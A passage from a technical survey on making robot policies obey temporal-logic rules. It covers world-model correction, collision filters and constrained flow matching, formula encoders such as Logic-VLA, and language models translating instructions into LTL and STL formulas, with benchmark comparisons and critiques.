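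Errors in the world model are harder to notice. If the model predicts a tilt of 3° when the real tilt will be 6°, the program finds no violation to correct. Guidance makes such errors more likely to matter because it searches for actions with high predicted scores, and some actions score highly only because the model mispredicts their effects.

### Correcting the world model during the run

After every action, the robot can compare what happened with what the model predicted. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, use this comparison to correct later predictions without retraining the model. Let $z_t$ be the observed state, in the compressed form that the model uses, and let $\bar z_t$ be a running estimate of where the robot should be. With a gain $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, each update can be written as

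$$e_t = z_t - \bar z_t, \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t) + \kappa e_t, \qquad \bar z_{t+1} = \bar z_t + (\hat z_{t+1} - z_t).$$

The corrected prediction $\hat z_{t+1}$ replaces the model's own prediction $f(z_t, a_t)$ in the guidance. Suppose the model predicts that each action will move the arm 2 cm, but a heavy load reduces the real movement to 1.5 cm. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the corrected predictions are 2.00, 1.75, 1.63 and 1.56 cm, approaching 1.5 cm. An and colleagues prove that the corrected prediction's error goes to zero if the model's own error settles to a constant, as it would under a steady load but not in a sudden collision.

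In tests by An and colleagues, the correction reduced the prediction error by up to 76.4%. The guidance steers the robot towards states that resemble expert demonstrations and uses no STL formula. Across seven simulated tasks with unfamiliar conditions, the average success rate was 40% for the base policy, 43% with ordinary guidance and 52% with the full method. The full method also gives more weight to the parts of the state that the robot's actions can influence, so feedback does not account for the whole gain. On three tasks, they separate the effects of feedback and this weighting. Success there averaged 36% with ordinary guidance, 42% with feedback and 47% with both.

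On a physical arm that started from unfamiliar positions, the success rate rose from 40% to 80% for putting a peach in a box and from 20% to 70% for opening a drawer, with 20 trials per setting.

*ReGuide* (2026) trains the dynamics model in advance on the policy's own successful and failed runs. A related method tested by An and colleagues averaged 45% on their seven tasks. More data and online correction address different errors, so a developer could use both.

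Combining feedback with STL would mean replacing the distance to expert states with robustness. The main obstacle is that a formula refers to measurable quantities such as tilt, while the compressed state is a list of numbers that have no individual meaning. Another model would have to estimate the tilt from those numbers, and it would introduce its own errors.

### Hard corrections for collisions

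Gradient guidance leaves open whether the finished chunk will comply. A control barrier function turns the rule into a constraint instead. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, use one in AEGIS, a filter that changes each action of a VLA after the model has generated it. Given the model's action $u_{\text{vla}}$, AEGIS solves

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{vla}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -10h,$$

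where $h$ is the distance between the gripper and an obstacle and $\dot h$ is its rate of change. At a distance of 1 cm, the gripper may approach at no more than 10 cm per second, and at zero distance it may not approach at all. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the most dangerous obstacle. Depth cameras then locate it, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter takes about a third of a millisecond per action.

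AEGIS accounts for only the next action, so it may intervene late and sharply. Hu and colleagues observed that the arm sometimes avoided an obstacle but ended up higher than it usually was in the training data. The policy then behaved erratically and did not finish the task.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, move the correction inside the generation of the chunk. They use a version of π0.5 with chunks of ten actions and ten flow steps. After each flow step, their software does the following:

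1. It adds up the planned movements to predict the gripper's next ten positions.
2. It computes the clearance $B_j$ at each position, which is the distance to the obstacle minus a safety margin of 1 cm.
3. It checks whether $B_j \ge 0.1\,B_{j-1}$ throughout, so that no action uses up more than 90% of the remaining clearance.
4. If the check fails, it finds the smallest change $\delta$ to the ten movements, measured by $\|\delta\|^2$, that makes every position pass.
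5. It adds $\delta$ to the chunk and continues with the next flow step.

Minimising the correction's squared size spreads it over several actions. Suppose the gripper would be 1 cm too close to a bottle at the fifth position. A correction that changes only the fifth movement by 1 cm has a squared size of 1, whereas one that changes each of the first five movements by 0.2 cm has a squared size of 0.2 and moves the fifth position just as far. The remaining flow steps let the policy adapt to the new path. The last correction comes after the last flow step, so the predicted path of the finished chunk is clear of the bottle whenever the solver finds a solution.

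Like AEGIS, this method enforces only "always avoid" and does not use an STL formula. English and colleagues' constraint implies the STL rule "always keep at least 1 cm away" over the ten predicted positions. An "eventually" rule would be harder to add because the solver would also have to choose the step at which the condition becomes true.

Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO to test such methods. It adds obstacles near the target or in the arm's path to 16 manipulation tasks, for a total of 1,600 runs.

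| Method | Runs without a collision | Task success | Task success, long tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, unmodified | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| English and colleagues | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

Avoiding collisions improved task success, whereas SafeDec's region rules reduced it. The improvement is plausible in a crowded scene, where an arm that knocks over a carton may bury the object it was supposed to pick up.

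The table makes the comparison between AEGIS and constrained flow matching look clearer than it is. The AEGIS figures are identical to those that Hu and colleagues published for movements without rotation, so English and colleagues probably did not rerun AEGIS. AEGIS had to find the obstacles with its cameras, and Hu and colleagues attribute most of its remaining collisions to errors in locating them. English and colleagues gave constrained flow matching the exact positions from the simulator, which alone could explain a 5-point difference in collision avoidance.

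The time limits also appear to differ. Hu and colleagues stopped runs after 300 steps, or 550 for long tasks, but English and colleagues' runs averaged 484 steps on one of the shorter tasks, and the extra time may have raised their success rate. The 33-point improvement on long tasks fits their explanation that late corrections accumulate and push the policy away from familiar states. Confirming that explanation would require running both methods with the same obstacle positions and time limits.

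Neither group reports how many runs were both successful and free of collisions. The published averages imply that this share is between 64.4% and 81.6% for English and colleagues and between 46.0% and 68.1% for AEGIS.

Constrained flow matching had collisions in 17% of runs even when it was given exact obstacle positions. The constraints cover only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something. The software also treats obstacles as spheres and assumes that the arm executes each planned movement exactly. On one task, only 46% of runs were collision-free, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suspect that their simplified shapes underestimated the clearance the gripper needed.

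### Deadlines beyond the end of the chunk

The arm in SafeLIBERO executes 20 actions per second, so a chunk of ten covers half a second. This is long enough to steer around a bottle but far too short for a rule such as "return to the dock within 60 seconds". As with SafeDec's one-step check, scoring "eventually docked" over such a short chunk either pulls the robot towards the dock from the start or gives no guidance until the last half second.

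A separate world model can in principle predict beyond the chunk, as Zoellner and colleagues note, but it needs the robot's later actions, which the policy chooses only after seeing new camera images. A backup policy could supply those actions, as it does in the lookahead test. Another option is to constrain only the last state of each chunk, for example by requiring that the time left exceed the travel time to the dock. Yüksel and colleagues' barrier function computes this travel time for a robot on an open floor. The time needed would be much harder to estimate for an arm that still has to grasp a cup, since it depends on more than distance.

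Zoellner and colleagues propose replacing step-by-step predictions with predictions of progress through the formula. An automaton would record which parts of the formula the robot has already satisfied, and a learned model would predict how each of the policy's possible behaviours would change that record. They have not yet tested the idea, and they consider long time horizons the most important problem for it to solve.

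## Training the policy to read the formula

A policy can also take the formula as an input and learn to comply with it. Most of the computation then happens during training, and the robot needs no lookahead, guidance or solver while it moves. Unlike SafeVLA, such a policy could avoid the bedroom in the morning and the bathroom in the afternoon without retraining.

### Turning a formula into numbers

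A neural network needs the formula as a set of numbers. *TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) starts from the formula's syntax tree, which has one node for each operator and predicate. The tree for the charging rule has seven nodes, with "and" at the top, $F_{[0,150]}$, $G_{[0,10]}$ and *Charger* on one branch, and $G_{[0,160]}$, "not" and *Bedroom* on the other. Each node carries eight numbers: its type, the start and end of its time window, the three coordinates and the size of the object it refers to, and a flag that marks the left side of an "until", because the order of the two sides matters.

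A graph neural network then passes information up the tree. In each round, every node $v$ combines its own vector $h_v$ with those of its children:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \gamma\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in \text{children}(v)} \psi\big(h_v^{(l)}, h_u^{(l)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\psi$ are learned functions, and $\bigoplus$ is an operation such as a sum or an average. After one round, the vector for $G_{[0,10]}$ contains information about the charger. That information reaches $F_{[0,150]}$ after two rounds and the "and" at the top after three. The program then pools all the nodes into one vector of 256 numbers. A flow-matching model uses this vector and the robot's starting state to turn random noise into a complete trajectory.

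Because the sum in a graph network ignores order, "A or B" and "B or A" produce the same vector. A network that reads the formula as a string of symbols has to learn this equivalence from examples. Meng and Fan tested both kinds of network, and both satisfied nearly all the formulas used in training. The graph networks did better on new formulas, mainly those that require visits in a certain order. Repeating a clause, which does not change a formula's meaning, also hurt the string-reading networks more.

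For each of five simulated robots, Meng and Fan generated 40,000 formulas and computed two demonstrations per formula with conventional planning methods. For each test formula, they drew 1,024 trajectories from the trained model and kept the one with the highest robustness. With a simulated car, the selected trajectories satisfied 97% of the training formulas but only 45% of the new ones, so the model had learned many individual formulas but not how to read formulas in general. On a robot arm, a version with fewer flow steps was 124 times as fast as a gradient-based planner and satisfied more formulas.

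### Finding the objects in images

TeLoGraF's formulas contain the exact position of every object. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have to find the charger with its cameras.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Perception and Planning*, trained S-MSP, a model that takes ceiling-camera images of a simulated factory, a formula and a starting position, and outputs a path of 80 waypoints. It learns to imitate expert paths, with an extra penalty based on smoothed robustness:

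$$\max(0,\ 0.2 - \rho).$$

A path with a robustness of 0.05 gets a penalty of 0.15, while any path at 0.2 or above gets none. Success was 71% with this cutoff at 0.2, 67% at 0 and 62% at 1.0. To keep the training stable, Ye and colleagues left out "not", "until" and nested temporal operators, so S-MSP cannot process a formula for "dock and stay".

The 71% success rate is for new formulas in a familiar factory layout. It rose to 88% with a repair step that searches for a better local path whenever a stretch fails a check. In three unfamiliar layouts, success was only 7% to 14%, or 11% to 23% with repair. S-MSP evidently learned the familiar layout much better than it learned to find regions in images.

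Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-TL-Action*, address the link between formula and image directly. They keep TeLoGraF's graph but replace each object's coordinates with an identity number, such as "object 3". The image becomes a grid of patches, each with its own vector. In a step called cross-attention, every node of the formula computes a weight for every patch and takes in a weighted average of the patches' vectors, and the patches then do the same with the nodes. An additional training loss teaches each node where to look:

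$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ground}} = -\log(\text{share of attention on the patches that contain the object}).$$

The loss is 1.61 if the *Charger* node puts 20% of its attention on the charger, and 0.22 if it puts 80% there. This loss uses object positions from the simulator, which are needed only during training.

The table compares Vision-TL-Action with a version that receives exact positions. A task counts as solved if at least one candidate trajectory satisfies the formula.

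| Robot and number of candidates | Exact positions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, 1 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Arm, 1,024 | 59.1% | 67.5% |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, 1 | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, 256 | 96.9% | 96.4% |

The results for large numbers of candidates are much less useful than they look, because Liu and colleagues used the simulator's object positions to pick the compliant trajectory out of 1,024. TeLoGraF can make this choice before the robot moves, because its formulas include the positions. A robot that knows the objects only from images cannot, so for now the single-candidate rows are closer to what it would achieve. With blank images, the arm still solved 23% of the tasks within 1,024 tries, so a fair share of the tasks hardly require seeing the scene.

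Another problem was that the arm's images showed all targets in one colour and all obstacles in another, so the model could not tell from the pixels which target was "object 3". When Liu and colleagues gave each identity number its own colour and trained both versions in the same way, success with 1,024 candidates rose from 51% to 64%. Real chargers and doors are not colour-coded by identity, so a practical system would need another way to match names to objects.

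Vision-TL-Action plans once, from the first images. Its successor, *GraF-VTA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), executes the first part of a plan, takes new images and plans again. With 1,024 candidates, replanning raised success on the simulated car from 23% to 64%.

### Logic-VLA: new lessons from old flights

In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add the formula as an input to a full VLA, π0.5. The policy takes camera images, an English instruction that sets the task, and a formula that sets the rules. They tested it on a simulated quadcopter.

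Wang and colleagues began with 3,000 collision-free flights through ten randomized warehouses. The flights cover six instructions, each requiring several regions to be reached in order. They fine-tuned π0.5 on these flights, without any formulas, to produce the base policy.

They generated formulas at random and scored existing flights against them, rather than recording new flights for every rule. A flight that happened to stay above 2 m for its first ten seconds can demonstrate that rule, along with many others. The formulas came from 90 templates that nest "always" and "eventually" up to three deep and combine them with "and" and "or". After filtering, 1,224 formulas had yielded 8,886 examples of compliance. For 6,754 of these, there was also a flight that clearly violated the same formula under the same instruction, in the same warehouse and from a nearby starting point. This gave 13,494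 matched pairs. The drawback is that the policy is trained only on rules that some recorded flight already obeyed.

The encoder is a graph network like TeLoGraF's, but instead of an object position, each predicate node stores the coordinate to compare ($x$, $y$ or $z$), the direction of the comparison and the threshold. The pooled vector becomes a few extra tokens, which π0.5 processes together with the image and instruction tokens.

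Wang and colleagues trained the encoder to predict robustness before connecting it to π0.5. The encoder takes a formula, a second network takes a flight, and together they predict $\tanh(\rho/s)$, where $\rho$ is the flight's robustness and $s$ is a fixed scale. The tanh function compresses large values, so with $s$ = 1 m, margins of 5 m and 9 m both give almost exactly 1. Training therefore concentrates on flights near the boundary between compliance and violation. To predict well, the encoder has to preserve the formula's thresholds and time windows, because changing "within 10 seconds" to "within 20 seconds" can turn a violation into compliance. Wang and colleagues discarded the second network after this training.

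The policy learns in two stages. In the first, it imitates the compliant flights, with the formula as an additional input. Training uses the usual flow-matching loss, so this stage does not teach the policy what a violation looks like.

### Learning from matched pairs

The second stage uses the pairs to make compliant flights more probable relative to violating ones. This kind of preference optimisation is common for language models, where the probability of a text can be computed directly from the model's outputs. For a flow-matching policy, computing the exact probability of an action chunk takes a lot of computation.

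Wang and colleagues therefore use the flow-matching loss as a stand-in. The program mixes a recorded chunk with random noise, has the network predict the direction in which to push the mixture, and measures how far the prediction is from the direction that leads back to the recorded chunk. A small error suggests the policy would readily produce this chunk.

*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) introduced this substitution for reinforcement learning. *ReFPO* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that a suitably weighted version of the loss estimates a lower bound on the log-probability, up to sign and a constant. The estimate can still be very poor. In a 32-dimensional experiment in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (2026), training with the substitute reached a reward of 0.910, although its log-probability ratios were off by 1,383 on average.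 The substitute can apparently indicate which way to change a policy without accurately measuring how much the probabilities change.

Let $\bar\ell^{+}$ be the average loss over chunks from the compliant flight and $\bar\ell^{-}$ the average over chunks from the violating one. The subscript "ref" marks a frozen copy of the policy after the first stage. The program computes how much each flight's loss has fallen since then, and compares the two:

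$$\Delta = \beta\big[(\bar\ell^{+}_{\text{ref}} - \bar\ell^{+}_{\theta}) - (\bar\ell^{-}_{\text{ref}} - \bar\ell^{-}_{\theta})\big].$$

Training pulls $\Delta$ towards a fixed target $c$, following Identity Preference Optimization. Once a pair reaches the target, separating the two flights further brings no benefit.

This objective has a loophole. Suppose both losses start at 0.50, and training raises the compliant flight's loss to 0.60 and the violating flight's to 0.90. With $\beta = 1$, $\Delta$ has grown from 0 to 0.30, which looks like progress, but the policy has become worse at producing the compliant flight. Wang and colleagues close the loophole with an anchor:

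$$\mathcal{L} = H(\Delta - c) + \lambda \max\big(0,\ \bar\ell^{+}_{\theta} - \bar\ell^{+}_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $H$ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. In the example, the anchor adds $0.10\lambda$. It is zero whenever the policy fits the compliant flight at least as well as it did after the first stage. *FlowPRO* (2026), a related method for flow-matching VLAs, instead keeps the ordinary imitation loss on the preferred actions switched on throughout.

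The losses are averaged over whole flights because a flight satisfies or violates the formula as a whole. Suppose one of two flights dips below 2 m in its twentieth second, violating "always above 2 m". The first 15 seconds of both flights may be the same. If every pair of chunks had to reach the target $c$ separately, the program would try to make the policy prefer one of two identical chunks. In the average, identical chunks cancel exactly because the program evaluates both with the same images and the same noise, so only the parts where the flights differ affect $\Delta$. A flight that violates an "eventually" formula may have no single bad chunk, since the violation consists of never arriving.

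Averaging does not identify which difference caused the violation. If the violating flight also took a slightly wider turn, training also discourages the wider turn. Over thousands of pairs, such accidental differences should largely cancel out.

### The drone results

Wang and colleagues used three test sets and flew each combination of formula, instruction and warehouse ten times. The first set contains formulas from training (600 flights). The second has familiar structures with new thresholds and time windows (990 flights), and the third has formulas from three templates they kept out of training (560 flights). Each cell gives the STL satisfaction rate, then the task success rate, as percentages.

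| Policy | Seen formulas | New parameters | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no formula | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
| First stage only (imitation) | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
| Imitation plus robustness | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| Same, with double weight on robustness | 78.8 / 45.0 | 72.1 / 47.4 | 81.8 / 42.0 |
| Logic-VLA, both stages | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

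Logic-VLA raised satisfaction by 25 to 41 points and lowered task success by at most 1.8 points. The gain was smaller on new formulas than on seen ones, but it is clear evidence that the policy uses the formula and has not just memorised rules. Satisfaction improved by about 25 points for both new structures and new parameters. New structures look easier only because the base policy already satisfied more of them by chance.

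Wang and colleagues do not report safe success, the share of flights that both comply with the formula and complete the task, but the table sets limits on it. On seen formulas, at most 18% of Logic-VLA's flights violated the formula and 11% failed the task, so its safe success rate is at least 71%. No other policy in the table can have a rate above 68.5%. By the same reasoning, Logic-VLA also ranks first on new structures, but the ranges overlap for new parameters, so the table does not show which policy is best there.

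### Why maximising robustness cost so much

The third and fourth policies in the table use the more obvious method of adding smoothed robustness to the imitation objective and maximising it directly. Doubling the weight on robustness raised satisfaction on seen formulas by 2.6 points but lowered task success by 23.5 points.

Robustness keeps rising after the rule is satisfied. Under "rise above 2 m within 10 seconds", a drone that climbs to 3 m scores 1 and one that climbs to 6 m scores 4, so training pushes the drone higher even if the region it has to reach is near the floor. The recorded scores are consistent with this. On seen formulas, the double-weight policy had an average robustness of 2.33, compared with 0.81 for Logic-VLA, yet it satisfied fewer formulas; the extra margin went to flights that did not need it. The double-weight policy's worst flight scored −5.79, compared with −1.62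 for Logic-VLA's worst.

Neither stage of Logic-VLA encourages the policy to maximise robustness without limit. Imitation treats every compliant flight as equally good, and the preference objective stops at its target. The cutoff in S-MSP's penalty has the same purpose. Wang and colleagues did not test a robustness loss with such a cutoff, so their result is evidence against unlimited maximisation, but a capped loss might have worked as well as preferences.

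Training on preferences has the practical advantage that nothing in the formula needs a gradient, because the program only has to score finished recordings. Direct maximisation needs a differentiable way to compute the trajectory from the policy's actions. That is trivial for this drone, whose actions are positions, but it would require a world model for an arm that tilts a can.

### Does the policy need a graph?

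A formula is text, so the simplest way to supply it is to append it to the instruction. Wang and colleagues trained a version that does this, using the same two stages. It satisfied 66.5% of seen formulas and 70.1% of those with new parameters, compared with 82.0% and 74.8% for the graph version. The graph version's advantage is less than 5 percentage points on formulas with new parameters, which matter more in practice. The text version also did better than the graph version did after imitation alone, so the preference stage probably contributes more than the encoding.

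Pretraining the encoder raised satisfaction of seen formulas after the first stage from 46.7% to 61.7%. With a randomly initialised encoder, the policy did barely better than the base policy, which never received the formula. On new parameters, pretraining raised satisfaction from 53.0% to 59.5%.

*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it replaced the English instruction with a graph. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm attempts five subtasks in a row, a policy built on an ordinary vision-language model completed an average of 3.49 subtasks with English instructions and 2.69 with graphs. After pretraining on robot data with graphs as input, it completed 3.80. A general-purpose model was trained on a great deal of English and no graphs of this kind, so a new input format starts at a disadvantage.

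### What the trained policy still lacks

Between 18% and 25% of Logic-VLA's flights violated the formula, and nothing in the system detects or prevents a coming violation. That rate may be acceptable for a preference such as "fly high where possible", but it is far too high for a rule about people.

The experiment also covers a narrow range of rules. Every predicate compares the drone's $x$, $y$ or $z$ coordinate with a number, so the policy never had to find an object mentioned in the formula. Wang and colleagues motivate their work with rules such as keeping a certain distance from a table, but they did not test any such rules. The encoder's operators do not include "until". The simulator moved the drone by updating its position directly, which leaves out much of the difficulty of flying.

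Results on harder rules are discouraging so far. Liu and colleagues adapted Logic-VLA and S-MSP to the simulated car to compare them with GraF-VTA. The formulas there refer to regions and obstacles that the model has to find in images. With a single candidate, Logic-VLA satisfied 1.6% of the formulas, S-MSP 0.8% and GraF-VTA only 17.2%. The ranking is uncertain because researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

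Deadlines are also a problem because Logic-VLA's inputs include neither a clock nor a record of what the drone has already done. On familiar routes, the drone's position gives a rough idea of the time, but it would not show that a delayed drone needs to hurry. With 256 candidates, adding one earlier set of images to GraF-VTA raised its success rate on the arm from 54% to about 62%. Recent images are still a poor substitute for a step counter, which would be easy to add.

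Training can also be combined with enforcement. The drone executes a chunk of 40 planned positions, or four seconds of flight, before the policy receives a new observation. Because the actions are positions, software could use rejection sampling, checking each chunk against an "always" rule and drawing another if it fails. A policy that already complies most of the time would rarely need a second attempt.

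## Having a language model write the formula and a controller carry it out

In the methods covered so far, a person writes the formula, which then restricts a learned policy. In another group of systems, a foundation model translates the instruction into a formula, and conventional planning and control software produces the motion. These systems have no learned action distribution to preserve, because the formula specifies the task as well as the rules. The main risk is that the model mistranslates the instruction, since the controller would then do the wrong thing even if it satisfied the formula perfectly.

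### From an instruction to a formula

The drone planner in *VernaCopter* (van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model GPT-4o a list of the objects in the scene, the coordinates of a box around each, and the longest time the solver can handle. The model can build a formula from two predicates ("inside a box" and "outside a box"), "and", "or" and the three temporal operators. For the instruction "Reach the goal while avoiding all obstacles", it combines "eventually inside" for the goal with "always outside" for each obstacle. A mixed-integer solver then computes the path.

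A fixed list of predicates keeps the model from referring to a sensor that the robot lacks, and a developer can test every predicate in advance. But the model cannot express a rule about anything missing from the list.

Several techniques make sure that the output is at least a well-formed formula. VernaCopter uses a second language model to check syntax. In *LTLCodeGen* (2025), the model writes a program that builds the formula. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces text generation with a small trained classifier for robots with a known range of tasks. The classifier answers fixed questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid and, if so, which one. A fixed program assembles the answers into a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), the older language without time windows. The classifier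 takes about a second per instruction on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

### How often the translation is wrong

A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. The table shows how often leading general-purpose models produced the right one.

| Benchmark | Logic | Anthropic model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands for a mine rover | LTL | Claude Opus 5.5: 97.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 96.2% |
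| Robot errands with named places and objects | LTL | Claude Opus 5.5: 91.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 88.5% |
| Deeply nested formulas | LTL | Claude Opus 5.5: 74.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 73.3% |
| DeepSTL | STL | Claude Opus 4.7: 66.0% | GPT-5.4: 51.5% |
| STL-Bench, English | STL | Claude Opus 4.7: 26% | GPT-5.4: 22% |

The first three rows come from Schön and colleagues, whose classifier scored 95.4%, 80.0% and 66.3% on the same benchmarks. The last two come from *ReasonSTL*, which tested older models. Schön and colleagues accept any formula logically equivalent to the reference, while *ReasonSTL* compares the formulas piece by piece and rejects some harmless variations, such as "rotational_speed" in place of "rpm". People who checked 100 of the English translations by Claude Opus 4.7 judged 53% to be correct.

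Even 53% is low, partly because STL-Bench is hard. Nearly three quarters of its requirements call for a calculation, such as converting "10,000 ft" to metres. Some of the reference formulas are also wrong. For example, one requirement is that a robot's gripper stay within 5 cm of a target, but the reference formula allows only 5 mm in each direction.

*ReasonSTL* sorts 75 of GPT-5.4's errors into overlapping categories. Numerical or unit errors and ambiguous signal names each occurred in 26 cases. The most common error, with 30 cases, was an invented event. For example, the model translated "if the current surges past 75 amperes" into a condition that holds only at the moment the current crosses 75 amperes. The reference condition holds for as long as the current is above 75 amperes, so a rule that depends on it applies for much longer.

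A calculator can fix the unit errors. The system in *ReasonSTL* is a small language model that calls tools to convert units and durations, and it scored 51% on the English part of STL-Bench by strict matching, compared with 42% for a version without tools or explicit reasoning. It still made mistakes of scope. One requirement concerned an antenna's pitch during a 120-second manoeuvre: if the pitch exceeds 0.8°, it must fall below 0.5° within 15 seconds. The correct formula contains

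$$G_{[0,120]}\big(\text{pitch} > 0.8 \;\Rightarrow\; F_{[0,15]}(\text{pitch} < 0.5)\big),$$

but the model left the "if" clause outside the "always". The clause then applies only at step 0. If the antenna starts at 0.3°, the clause is true from the outset, and the pitch can later stay at 1° for the rest of the manoeuvre without breaking it.

### Voting, abstaining and asking

A language model can translate the same instruction many times, and the software can keep the most common answer. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues have a model paraphrase each command 20 times and translate each paraphrase ten times. A program groups the 200 LTL formulas by logical equivalence, so different ways of writing the same requirement count together, and picks a formula from the largest group. Voting raised accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for a robot arm.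 Those commands were synthetic, but voting also raised accuracy on two datasets of commands written by people, from 92.7% to 96.6% and from 91.0% to 96.0%.

Wu and colleagues reason that a model with more than 50% accuracy becomes reliable through majority voting. With 60% accuracy and independent errors, the majority of 200 translations would be right more than 99% of the time. But a model could reach 60% by always translating six commands in ten correctly and always mistranslating the other four, and voting would then change nothing. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found a similar pattern, with models doing well on most requirements but failing persistently on a few. Regular structure mattered more than how complicated a requirement looked.

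Agreement among repeated samples is a weak signal that an STL translation is correct. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested it on GPT-5.2 in *SCP-NL2TL*. A wrong translation showed more disagreement among samples than a correct one in 65.5% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Translating the formula back into English and having a language model compare the result with the instruction did no better, at 63.4%. Agreement worked much better for a fine-tuned model writing in a spatial logic, at 86.7%.

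Wang, Luo and colleagues combine the two signals into a suspicion score and let the software decline to translate. They choose the acceptance threshold from instructions with known answers. If $n$ is the number of these instructions and $E$ the number of wrong translations that a threshold would accept, they take the loosest threshold with

$$\frac{E + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

With 199 calibration instructions and a risk budget $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold must be set so that the software accepts at most nine wrong formulas on those instructions. If future instructions resemble the calibration set, the average chance that the software accepts a wrong formula is then at most 5%.

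That 5% limit is a share of all instructions, including those the software declines. If the software accepts only one instruction in five, a quarter of the accepted formulas could be wrong. The method also cannot make a poor translator useful. If the translator is wrong half the time, the software could accept 55% of instructions within the 5% limit with a perfect suspicion score, but only 10% with an uninformative one.

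Some errors come from the instruction itself, and only the user can resolve them. For example, "Go to the kitchen and avoid the table" does not specify how far to stay from the table. VernaCopter prompts the model to ask at least one question before it writes a formula, such as whether the drone should avoid a certain object. The user then sees the planned path and can accept or reject it. Another program lists which boxes the path enters and when, and a language model compares this list with the task. According to van de Laar and colleagues, AutoTAMP, an earlier system that also turns language into STL for a solver, corrects syntax with fixed rules and checks the meaning by showing the model the original task again.

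When VernaCopter's solver finds no path, it sends the formula back to the syntax checker for adjustment. The checker has instructions not to change the formula's meaning, but any change that makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable also changes its meaning. It would be safer to ask the user which requirement to relax.

VernaCopter reached the goal without a collision in all 50 runs of an obstacle course and all 50 runs of a treasure hunt. When the language model wrote the path directly, it reached the goal in 51% of obstacle course runs and 4% of treasure hunt runs. Each scenario used one fixed command and no conversation, so the tests show that the solver produces consistent paths, but they don't measure how well the system translates varied instructions or whether its questions help.

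### What linear temporal logic leaves out

SELP and a system called LIMP use LTL, which suits tasks that are mainly about the order of steps. They convert the formula into an automaton that records which parts of the task the robot has completed.

In SELP, the automaton restricts a language model that writes a plan such as "go to B, then go to A". Suppose the user has forbidden visiting A before B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.75 of being the first stop and B a probability of 0.19. No plan that starts with A can satisfy the formula, so the software sets A's probability to zero and rescales the rest, which raises B to 0.76. This hard decoding, applied to whole plan steps, raised the share of drone plans that satisfied every constraint from 80.8% to 95.2%.

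Quartey, Rosen and colleagues designed LIMP (*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*) for places without a labelled map. The language model writes predicates for being near, picking up or releasing an object, and can identify the object by its surroundings, such as "the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove". A vision model finds every candidate in the robot's earlier images, and a program keeps those whose position fits the description. Fixed rules then translate the automaton back into English so that the user can correct it. A language model could repeat its original misreading of the instruction in this translation, which fixed rules cannot do, but people often approve faulty formulas even when they read them in English.

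In a test without user corrections, LIMP produced a fully correct plan for 79% of 39 instructions that combined spatial descriptions with constraints on order. Two alternatives, in which the same language model wrote a list of steps or a program, did so for 38%. Both used LIMP's object finder and path planner, so the difference probably comes from the logic. LIMP did worse than the list of steps on requests with unstated details, such as when a user mentions liking fruit and asks for something suitable on the yellow sofa.

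LTL has no direct way to express "within 60 seconds" or "at least 10 cm from the edge". The mine rover of Schön and colleagues must leave the blast zone within 60 seconds of placing an explosive charge. Their LTL formula needs a special proposition, *deadline_60*, that a clock outside the formula switches on:

$$G\big(\text{explosive} \Rightarrow (\neg\text{deadline\_60}\; U\; \neg\text{blast\_zone})\big).$$

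The rover has three such clocks, for 30, 60 and 120 seconds, so an engineer would have to add a fourth for a 45-second limit. In STL, the requirement is $G_{[0,T]}(\text{explosive} \Rightarrow F_{[0,60]}\,\neg\text{blast\_zone})$, and changing the limit only requires replacing the 60. Distances cause the same difficulty. LIMP defines "near" outside the formula, and its automaton tracks only whether the robot is near, so a controller has no margin to improve.

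### STeP: one formula, several subtasks

STeP, by Torshizi and colleagues, uses STL from the instruction down to the arm's movements. A vision-language model, GPT-5.4 in the experiments, looks at the scene and writes one formula for the whole task in a fixed pattern:

$$\phi = G_{[0,T]}\,\chi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge G_{[0,T]}\,\chi_p \;\wedge\; \phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_n.$$

The conditions $\chi_1$ to $\chi_p$ must hold throughout the task. The formulas $\phi_1$ to $\phi_n$ are goals, each an "eventually" or an "until" with its own time window. Consecutive windows must not overlap, so the goals have a definite order. If the timing of one goal depends on an earlier one, the model nests the later goal inside the earlier one.

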